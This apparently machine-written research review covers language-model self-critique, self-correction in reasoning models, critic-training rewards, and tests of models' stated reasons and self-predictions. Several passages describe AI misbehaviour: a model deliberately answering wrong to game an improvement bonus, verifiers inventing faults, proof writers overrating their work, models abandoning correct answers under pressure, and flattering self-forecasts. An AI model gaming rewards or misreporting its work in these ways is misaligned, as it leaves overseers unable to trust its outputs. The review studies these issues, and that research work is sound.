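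Such guesses can still be useful. When the researchers searched for better wordings of prompts from the first two rounds of diagnosis, the best results on most tasks beat those from rewording the original prompts. The diagnoses had introduced helpful ideas, even if those ideas didn't come from the errors shown.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. Some prompt optimizers treat written feedback like a gradient, which is used in training to determine the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters. If feedback worked this way, wrong answer keys should push the prompt in the wrong direction. The researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones for GPQA science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling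 the truth.

None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant loss of accuracy. Leaving out the answers caused a significant loss only on Web of Lies. Wrong answers still show the optimizer what kind of answer the task calls for, which may be why they did less harm than missing ones. On GPQA and the arithmetic problems, prompts also improved when the optimizer saw no examples and was only told to make the prompt better, though feedback from examples helped more on the arithmetic problems.

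Correct answers may still be useful despite these null results. Six of the comparisons used 30 runs per condition and had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. The other six used five runs per condition and had a 12% chance. Smaller losses could easily have gone unnoticed in either group.

### A false reason for a better prompt

Melcer and colleagues traced the origin of one very successful Web of Lies prompt. The target model had answered "unknown" for every person in a group of puzzles. A critic model marked these answers wrong and wrote that all three people in one puzzle told the truth, when in fact one person's truthfulness could not be determined. The optimizer went further and wrote that these puzzles always have definite answers. Its new prompt instructed the target never to accept "unknown" prematurely and to treat the temptation to do so as a sign that more analysis was needed.

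The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because the target answered "unknown" too often and that is rarely the right answer in this set. When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, this one made a clear difference. When the optimizer could see the correct answers, it typically wrote a milder and more accurate instruction, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". With that kind of instruction, the target still often gave up early and was less accurate.

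This prompt would rightly pass a test on held-out puzzles with the same mix of answers. But its stated reason implies that it will work on any puzzle of this type, and the prompt would probably do harm on a set with many undecidable cases. Checking the reason therefore matters most when someone plans to use the change on tasks unlike those that produced it.

### Supplying a correct critique

If a critique's content makes no difference, the critique may be bad or the model may be unable to use a good one. Researchers can tell these apart by giving the model correct information about its error.

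In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words, with the first wrong step marked. The best model they tested, GPT-4, located the mistake in only about half of the solutions. When the researchers supplied the location, without explaining the error, the model writing the solution replaced the faulty step with a different one and continued from there. This corrected many wrong answers, more than replacing a randomly chosen step did.

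*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the solver much more information. A feedback model, usually GPT-4.1 mini, was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution. Its feedback was meant to explain what was wrong without revealing the final answer, and a program masked the answer if it appeared. The solver had up to ten attempts, with all earlier answers and feedback included in its prompt. As in the experiments with oracle labels, only wrong answers went back for revision.

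The researchers compared this detailed feedback with the bare message "The answer is wrong!" on three Llama models. The bare message works as a placebo because it contains no diagnosis. Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with detailed feedback and about 47% with the bare message. On GPQA, it solved 96.5% and about 86%. The content of a critique can therefore matter a great deal when its source has access to the correct answer. Some of the benefit may have come from solution steps in the feedback, since the program masked only the final answer.

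Even so, every model's accuracy levelled off below what it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. On AIME, the best models remained 15 to 25% below that target. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong, with and without extended reasoning. It labelled 63–72% of the failures on two tests of general knowledge, and 86–100% on GPQA and AIME, as "feedback resistance", meaning that the model didn't incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Human readers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

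"Resistance" may suggest more stubbornness than the evidence supports. The term also covers a model that understands the feedback but can't carry out the next step of a hard proof. On multiplication with rules borrowed from another number system, no model got above 20%, which looks more like a lack of skill. But stubbornness did occur on multiple-choice questions, where models often kept returning to one or two options after being told these were wrong, although trying each option in turn would have led them to the right one.

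The researchers found no support for the obvious explanations of why models resist feedback. Models weren't more resistant when they had been more confident in their first answer or when the topic was more familiar, and different models kept failing on different questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already known to be wrong improved the results but didn't close the gap. These were strong models in early 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better.

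### Scoring a critique by its revisions

People usually judge a critique by reading it. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, judge it by what happens when a model acts on it. They define critique utility as the probability that a revision written with the critique is preferred to the original response. To estimate it, they generate several revisions from the same critique and have a judge model compare each with the original:

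critique utility ≈ (wins + ½ × ties) / number of comparisons

If the revision wins six of ten comparisons, ties two and loses two, the utility is 0.7. In training, each critique led to five revisions, and the judge compared each one twice, reversing the order of the two responses the second time.

Yu and colleagues used this score to train critics and compared them with critics trained the usual way, on a judge's preference between two critiques. The table shows average critique utility, as judged by GPT-4, across five types of task.

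| Critic | Before training | Trained on opinions of critiques | Trained on critique utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

Two of the critics got no better or slightly worse when trained on a judge's opinions of critiques, so the critiques a judge likes aren't necessarily the ones that lead to better revisions. The critics trained on critique utility also led to more correct answers on benchmarks of mathematics, code and general knowledge, a gain beyond the expected rise in critique utility.

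A utility of 70% includes whatever the model would have achieved without the critic. When the models revised their responses without a critique, the judge's average preference score was 72.6%, and three of the five untrained critics scored below that. The critique's contribution is the difference from this baseline, which is about 8.5 points for the trained LLaMA-2-7B critic.

The score also depends on which model does the revising. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that larger models followed identical critiques more closely and improved more, while larger critics didn't reliably bring larger gains. A critique that helps one model may do little for another, so evaluators need to measure its usefulness with the model that will use it.

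### Finding, stating and acting on a fault

A critique causes a repair only if the model finds the fault, states it and then acts on that statement. The experiments point to failures at different steps, and the remedy depends on which step failed.

The models that Tyen and colleagues tested struggled mainly with finding errors. *Self-Contrast* (2024) found the same problem in school arithmetic. Among wrong answers that stayed wrong after revision, 53.5% came with feedback that confidently named false errors, and 45.3% with feedback that changed from one request to the next. Prompt optimizers seem to have this weakness too, since they gave much the same diagnoses for false errors as for real ones. Asking a model for several critiques of the same answer is an easy way to detect part of the problem, because critiques that contradict one another can't all be right. Agreement is weaker evidence,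 because a model can repeat the same false diagnosis every time.

A model may also detect a fault without being able to state it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to judge summaries and write critiques of them. The models were better at telling good summaries from flawed ones than at writing critiques that identified the flaws. Even the large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they couldn't or didn't express in their critiques. In such a case, a simple score from the model could be more informative than its critique, and an unconvincing critique doesn't mean the answer is sound.

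The clearest failures to act on a critique come from *Feedback Friction* and from the smallest revisers in the Qwen3 experiments. When the largest model wrote the first answer and the critique, revision made results worse in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size. Yang and colleagues read 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique wasn't misleading, but the reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to follow it. In the other nine, the reviser followed bad advice that the largest reviser ignored, so a better critic would have helped in at most those nine cases.

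A model can have trouble acting on feedback in one task even if it rarely does in others. Madaan and colleagues seldom blamed failed revisions in mathematics and code on poor execution of the feedback, but in dialogue they found that revisions ignored the feedback in 25% of cases and introduced a new problem in 20%.

In prompt optimization, the target model also has to follow the new prompt. Ma and colleagues inserted simple instructions into prompts, such as including the word "Alright" in the response. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 followed them less than half the time in most rounds. So an optimizer could diagnose an error correctly and write a sensible instruction without improving the target's performance.

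It is harder to say which link fails most often overall. Cupiał and colleagues found that differences between the models receiving feedback explained 77–96% of the variation in gains, while differences between teachers explained only 1–12%. They conclude that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck. But some models also gain more than others from retrying without feedback, and the receiving models' share includes that difference. Subtracting each model's gain without feedback before comparing models and teachers would give a better estimate of how well each model uses feedback.

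## Reflection in models trained to reason and correct themselves

Most of the revisions described so far came in response to a separate prompt. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, also revise on their own. Their developers train them to write a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before the answer that the user sees. Traces contain many checks and reconsidered steps. In the train example, a model might calculate 16:15 in its trace, add the minutes again, get the same result and only then state the answer.

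Such a passage counts as self-correction only if the answer was wrong before it and right afterwards. Researchers can test this by finding each candidate answer the model reaches in a trace, scoring them all, and comparing the first with the last. The accuracy of the first candidates is roughly what the model would have scored if it had stopped there.

### Comparing the first candidate with the final answer

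Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, applied this method to eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Each model wrote 3,427 traces for problems from five competition mathematics datasets. Another language model marked the candidate answers, and human checkers accepted about 94% of the 426 they examined.

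The researchers call the text between two candidate answers a reflection. A confirmatory reflection leaves the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong, while a corrective one changes a wrong answer to a right one. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Depending on the model, final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first candidates, although the text after the first candidate took up about 17–48% of the tokens.

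The 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is. Most first candidates were right, so checking them should have confirmed them. A model that restates a right answer five times also adds five confirmatory reflections to the count. A fairer measure is how much of the initial error disappeared. The table averages the paper's results over the eight models, and the last column divides the net gain by the share of first candidates that were wrong.

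| Problem set | Candidates per trace | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 4.6 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 4.8 | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 5.6 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

Reflection fixed almost nothing on AIME 2024 but removed about two fifths of the errors on MATH-500, the easiest set. Extraction errors could account for a good part of the MATH-500 gain. If the extractor picks up an intermediate value as a candidate answer, the real answer later in the trace looks like a correction. About 6% of candidates were marked incorrectly, which is large relative to the 9% of first candidates that were wrong on MATH-500.

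Kang and colleagues also tested reflection by cutting it off. When a small detector stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and token use fell by 30%. The 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5-point gain from reflection found by comparing this model's candidate answers. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled. Reflection after the first candidate therefore improves accuracy, but whether it justifies the extra tokens depends on how else they could be used. Ten full attempts by this model use about as many tokens as 14 that stop at the first candidate, so a fair test would compare majority votes over the two groups.

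### Checks made before the first candidate

Models also check their work earlier in the trace, when they have only intermediate results, and comparing candidates does not measure these checks. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted 19.1 checks of recent steps per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one, and the model was significantly more likely to use it in deriving a correct final answer.

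*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that about 85–95% of rechecks confirmed earlier reasoning, including intermediate results. Both findings can be true, although they seem to conflict. If one in ten of those 19 checks caught an error, the model would correct about two steps per trace, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. Self-correction may therefore already be responsible for the first candidate's accuracy. The low gain after the first candidate shows only that rechecking a finished answer adds little.

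### Training on traces with more reflection

If late reflections rarely change an answer, why do models trained on traces full of them do better? To find out, Kang and colleagues took traces that repeated the right answer many times and cut copies of them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each version, using the same total number of tokens each time.

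Training on the longest version of the Qwen3-8B traces led to accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first candidate answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflections for only 0.3. The split was less extreme with traces from DeepSeek-R1, where first candidates accounted for 2.65 points and later reflections for 1.15. The researchers suggest that traces with several reflections expose the model to several routes to the same answer, which helps it solve new problems on the first try. They didn't test this explanation directly.

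Those training traces mostly confirmed right answers, so they contained few examples of correction. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, varying the share of problems for which the trace contained a real correction from 0% to 100%. The trained models' chance of following a wrong candidate with a right one stayed at around 4–6%, with no upward trend. Reinforcement learning, which lets a model generate its own answers and makes rewarded ones more likely, produced a similar pattern. It raised the first-candidate accuracy of two other models by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but the additional gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

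### Three ways to raise the final score

A developer who trains a model to correct itself usually reports that its final answers have improved. In the invented 200-question example, the model got 120 answers right at first, repaired 20 and damaged 12, ending with 128. After training, it might end with about 140 for any of these reasons:

| What improved | Right at first | Repaired | Damaged | Right at the end |
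|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 140 | 15 of 60 | 14 of 140 | 141 |
| Detection of errors | 120 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 120 | 140 |
| Repair of errors | 120 | 32 of 80 | 12 of 120 | 140 |

Only the last two rows show improvements in self-correction. The second row shows better detection because the model leaves every right answer unchanged and still corrects as many wrong ones. But a model can spoil fewer right answers or correct more wrong ones for several reasons, so properly separating detection from repair requires a record of which answers the model judged to be wrong.

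### Why imitating corrections fails

One way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it on examples of self-correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In a version of STaR, they had the model attempt MATH problems twice, kept the cases in which the second attempt fixed the first, and trained the model to imitate them. For another method, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The last row of the table shows their own method, SCoRe. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the paper's figures, which are given as shares of all problems.

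| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right answers to keep | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right answers to keep | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Imitation mostly taught the model when to leave its answers alone, and plain STaR didn't teach even that. With the added examples, the Pair-SFT model stopped changing its results. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse", in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it with minor or no edits.

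They also found a problem with the examples: they contain errors the model made before training, and it makes different errors as training changes it. During Pair-SFT, the model got steadily better at correcting a stored set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. In programming, a Pair-SFT version of Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but its score fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs. A model's success at repairing errors from another source is therefore weak evidence that it can correct its own.

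### How SCoRe rewards improvement

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated errors because the model trains on answers it has just written, but it can collapse in the same way. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow. Repeating a correct first answer receives the same reward as correcting a wrong one, so the reward does not favor learning to correct.

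SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer and pays a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can't raise its reward by answering better at once, so it has to learn to make useful changes. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus for improvement. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

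α × (r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original model, the four possible outcomes earn these rewards:

| First answer → second answer | First reward | Second reward with bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model could exploit this reward. If it knows the answer, it would receive a total of 2 for giving it twice, but 11 for first writing something wrong and then "correcting" it. Its measured improvement would be very large, even though its final answers would be no better.

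SCoRe largely removes the incentive to give a wrong first answer on purpose, because it credits each answer only with its own reward. A wrong first answer gets 0 even if it makes a large bonus possible on the second. If training also credited the first answer with a fraction γ of the second reward, a deliberate mistake would increase the first answer's total credit whenever γ × α exceeded 1. First answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model learned to spoil them. Anyone who reports a gain from a reward like this should publish that comparison, since the gap in accuracy between the two answers can widen either because the second got better or because the first got worse.

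### How much of SCoRe's gain is self-correction

The paper's headline result on MATH is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, as revision went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. If the untrained model had started at 60% accuracy and revised at its usual rates, fixing wrong answers would have added 3.9 points and spoiling correct ones would have removed 18. With SCoRe, the figures were 5.8 and 1.4. Fixing more wrong answers therefore accounts for about 2 points of the difference, and spoiling fewer correct ones for nearly 17.

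Because revision made the original model's answers worse, SCoRe is better compared with that model's first answers, 52.6% of which were right. SCoRe's final score is 11.8 points higher, with 7.4 points from better first answers and 4.4 from revision. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers scored 61.8% on its first try, which was higher than SCoRe's first-try score. SCoRe's final score was 2.6 points above that model's, but required a second answer.

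The correction itself is probably real. On the 500 test problems, SCoRe repaired 29 wrong answers and damaged 7 right ones (McNemar test, p ≈ 0.0003), though the test doesn't account for variation between training runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, SCoRe raised the repair rate from 17% to 32% and lowered the damage rate from 9% to 6%. Its first answers there were slightly worse than the original model's, so the whole gain came from revision.

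SCoRe also did better than majority voting with the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per MATH problem, an ordinary majority vote gained 7.4 points over a single answer, while using half the solutions as first answers and the other half as revisions gained 10.5. This is better evidence than most untrained methods have produced, although the comparison did not match the number of tokens. It supports revision rather than critique, because the prompt told the model to output only the corrected solution.

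### Separate rewards for judging and for advice

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate critic to critique the answers of another model, called the actor. Both start from the same base model, but reinforcement learning updates only the critic. The actor's first answers therefore stay the same, so any gain must come from the critique and the revision that follows it.

Xi and colleagues first rewarded the critic only for what the actor did with its critique. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the actor to keep its answers, including many wrong ones. When the reward gave the most credit for correcting wrong answers, the critic became too aggressive, and the actor changed more right answers to wrong ones. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse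 at judging the other.

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic to judge before it trains it to advise. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward if its verdict on the answer is correct. In the second, it earns a reward if the actor's revision is right, plus a smaller one for the verdict, and a penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage. These are the results on MATH for a 3B version of Qwen2.5, which got 36.9% right without a critic:

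| Critic | Correct verdicts | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| After the first stage | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| After both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The first stage raised the share of correct verdicts by 12 points but accuracy by less than 2. The second stage raised the share of correct verdicts by only another 4 points, but accuracy by 2.7. So judging answers much better made the critic only slightly more useful until it also learned to give advice that the actor could use. The fully trained critic still led to higher accuracy than the others when an oracle label identified the wrong answers, which made the critic's verdict unnecessary. This is a further sign that its advice had improved.

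For a 7B model, the full method raised accuracy on MATH from 45.7% to 58.4%. An actor trained directly by reinforcement learning reached 52.4% with a majority vote over three answers, which takes the same number of model calls as an answer, a critique and a revision.

The share of correct verdicts also needs a baseline. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, a reasoning model got only 21.6% right at first. A critic that approved every answer would therefore have been correct 21.6% of the time, and one that rejected every answer about 78% of the time. The critic trained by imitation gave correct verdicts on 24.4% of the answers. Accuracy after revision still rose by 8.1 points, which can hardly have come from good error detection. Critique-RL more than doubled the share of correct verdicts, to 51.1%, but added only 0.6 points of accuracy.

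### Rewarding an honest assessment of a proof

A mathematical proof can't be scored by comparing its last line with an answer key. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to score proofs as experts had: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

A verifier trained this way can earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the reason. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults the verifier named exist and justify the score. When they added its judgments to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores became no more accurate. The meta-verifier supplied the quality ratings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

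The model that writes the proofs had the opposite fault. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward so that 76% depended on the proof's score and 24% on the self-assessment. To earn the second part, the model has to predict the verifier's score and name real faults. If its analysis is otherwise accurate, the extreme cases work out as follows:

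| Proof | Model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

The model earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a higher one still for fixing it. Unlike a bonus for improvement, this reward gives the model no reason to write a bad proof on purpose, because an honestly described failure earns only 0.24.

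The trained model then revised its proofs of 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, up to seven times each, stopping early if it gave a proof a perfect score. Average quality rose substantially with more rounds. When the model made 32 separate attempts at each problem, the one it rated highest was also much better than the average attempt. However, the verifier graded the proofs, and the proof-writing model had started as a copy of a verifier and learned to predict its scores. If both overlook the same kind of error, proofs containing it will be counted as successes.

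Human experts graded the proofs for three competitions. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified real faults in its own proof. This is the strongest evidence that a model can learn to assess its own work on hard tasks, though it covers only 24 problems. It doesn't show how much self-assessment contributed to the scores, because the large search may also have raised them. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and could add 512 more in each of up to 16 rounds.

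### Unreliable detection and repair in later tests

Training a model to judge answers can also help it while it is still reasoning. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained to judge their own solutions became more accurate judges and recovered more often from mistakes that GPT-4.1 had planted in partial solutions. Planted mistakes may be easier for a model to notice than its own, for the same reason that Pair-SFT did well on another model's programs.

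Agents still do not reliably detect and repair their own errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check signalled an error, it was usually right, but the agents missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they detected. They could also run commands to test their work, which gave them external feedback that should make correction easier.

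Models with higher repair rates also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.98 across the ten models. That doesn't prove that training an agent in repair would raise its score as much, because a stronger model is likely to be better at both, and every successful repair counts towards the final score.

Learning to correct an answer on request doesn't teach a model to defend a right one. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had other models argue against the answers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer only 53.3% of the time when it started right and the challenger was wrong, compared with 84.1% when it started wrong and the challenger was right. For Gemma, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%, so both models mostly gave in. Training with SCoRe improved their first answers, but they still gave up right answers about as often as the untrained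 models.

Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models to argue against their own answers, judge the argument and answer again. The reward gave full credit for a right first answer and penalized surrendering a right answer as heavily as rejecting a valid objection. Compared with the other training methods, this lowered the share of right answers surrendered to leading models by an average of 25 points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. Removing the content of the arguments, along with the rewards that depended on it, eliminated about half to two thirds of the gain.

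## Testing stated reasons and intentions against behaviour

Besides criticizing their output, models explain their actions and state their intentions. An agent might write "I skipped the test because the file was missing" or "I would never delete your data without asking." Evaluators can't look up the true cause of a model's action, and the promise is about events that haven't happened yet, but they can test whether the model behaves as each statement implies.

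To test a stated reason, evaluators change only the factor it refers to and check whether the output changes. In the train example, suppose the model's stated reason for answering 16:05 is that the question gave the journey time in minutes. If that's true, the model should make the mistake less often when the question gives the time as "one hour and 35 minutes." Evaluators need many runs of each version to rule out chance.

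Researchers test a model's stated intention by asking it to predict how often it will do something, then measuring its behaviour in separate sessions. The model must not see its prediction during those sessions, or it may act to match it.

### Changing the suspected cause

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the first test with a system called CHIVE (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026). It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then picks out unexpected behavior, proposes causes, and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures the behavior again.

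In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanations usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error because they sound like the limits of a range.

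| Version of the prompt | Wrong descriptions of the range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |

The pair of names clearly matters and the surrounding program doesn't. The comment may not have helped, because a drop from 26 to 22 errors in 30 responses could easily be due to chance.

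The investigator, not Gemma, wrote this explanation. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits and treat the written explanations as fallible, because a cause that passes the test may be one of several.

They then had two Qwen models answer questions that contained a hint, and asked each model to predict whether its answer would have been different without the hint. Some hints were a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute. Others were cues in exam questions, such as a professor's supposed answer. The hint had changed the answer in exactly half of the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's error rates.

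| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model almost always said that the hint had mattered, while the large one usually said that it hadn't, so both did little or no better than guessing.

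The training used about 37,000 to 40,000 yes-or-no questions from CHIVE's experiments and didn't target these hints, so the improvement carried over to a new kind of task. An outside observer who read the same conversation still did better in three of the four rows. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak observers predict the model's behavior but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named edits that often didn't have the stated effect.

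### Predicting behavior before measuring it

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applies the second test to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Its nine evaluations cover behavior such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and cheating for a higher score. In one, a model answers exam questions and a user then insists that a different option is right. Blandfort and Pawar measure the share of right answers the model gives up in each subject, and correlate these shares with the model's predictions.

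The table shows average correlations across all models and evaluations, published in September 2026.

| Information provided | Model's prediction about itself | Alternative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same model asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, Claude Sonnet 4 with the same record |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same model asked about AI agents in general |
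| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35, average of what other models predicted about themselves |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself gave no advantage over the alternatives. With the behavioral record, the outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted a model's behavior significantly better than the model itself did. This may be because Claude Sonnet 4 reads such records more skillfully than some of the smaller models do. In a second comparison that avoids this problem, the models predicted their own behavior from their own record no better than they predicted another model's behavior from that model's record.

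The 0.35 in the last row is partly due to averaging, which cancels out the errors of individual models. Without averaging, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. This suggests that the models were mostly describing how AI assistants behave in general.

A model's failure to predict its own behaviour is weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge if it behaves much like other models. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam accuracy was specific to a model, because most models do badly on the same subjects. For breaking an airline's booking policy, the share was about 97%. The models' predictions were also weak on this test, but it had only seven conditions per model, and the models saw only the opening of each long conversation.

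### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance variation. The highest correlation it could be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose a model gives up about half of its answers under pressure, and evaluators test 20 answers per subject. The measured rate for a subject will then typically miss the true rate by √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 percentage points. If the true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the share of the measured variation that is real, called the reliability, is

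15² / (15² + 11.2²) ≈ 0.64

The noise ceiling is 0.80, the square root of the reliability. A correlation of 0.24 would be 30% of the maximum possible.

Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate how well predictions could score given measurement noise, for each model and evaluation. They excluded cases with reliability below 0.5. When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions reached a median of 27% of this ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of the predictions' poor performance.

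### Flattering predictions

The models consistently made more favourable predictions for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

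The frontier models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge over the smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small difference. Training Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, raised its score from 46% to 74% on new prompts of this kind, but hardly improved its predictions of its general tendencies (the correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19). Training a model on records of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so evaluators have to measure it again before scoring the model's predictions.

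### Explanations that help an observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more useful information in models' explanations of their own answers. They tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then tried to predict how the first would answer a similar question that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.

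The predictor always saw the original question and answer, and guessed once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the benefit as normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the explanation has removed 8 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 27%. Across the 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 more correct predictions per hundred.

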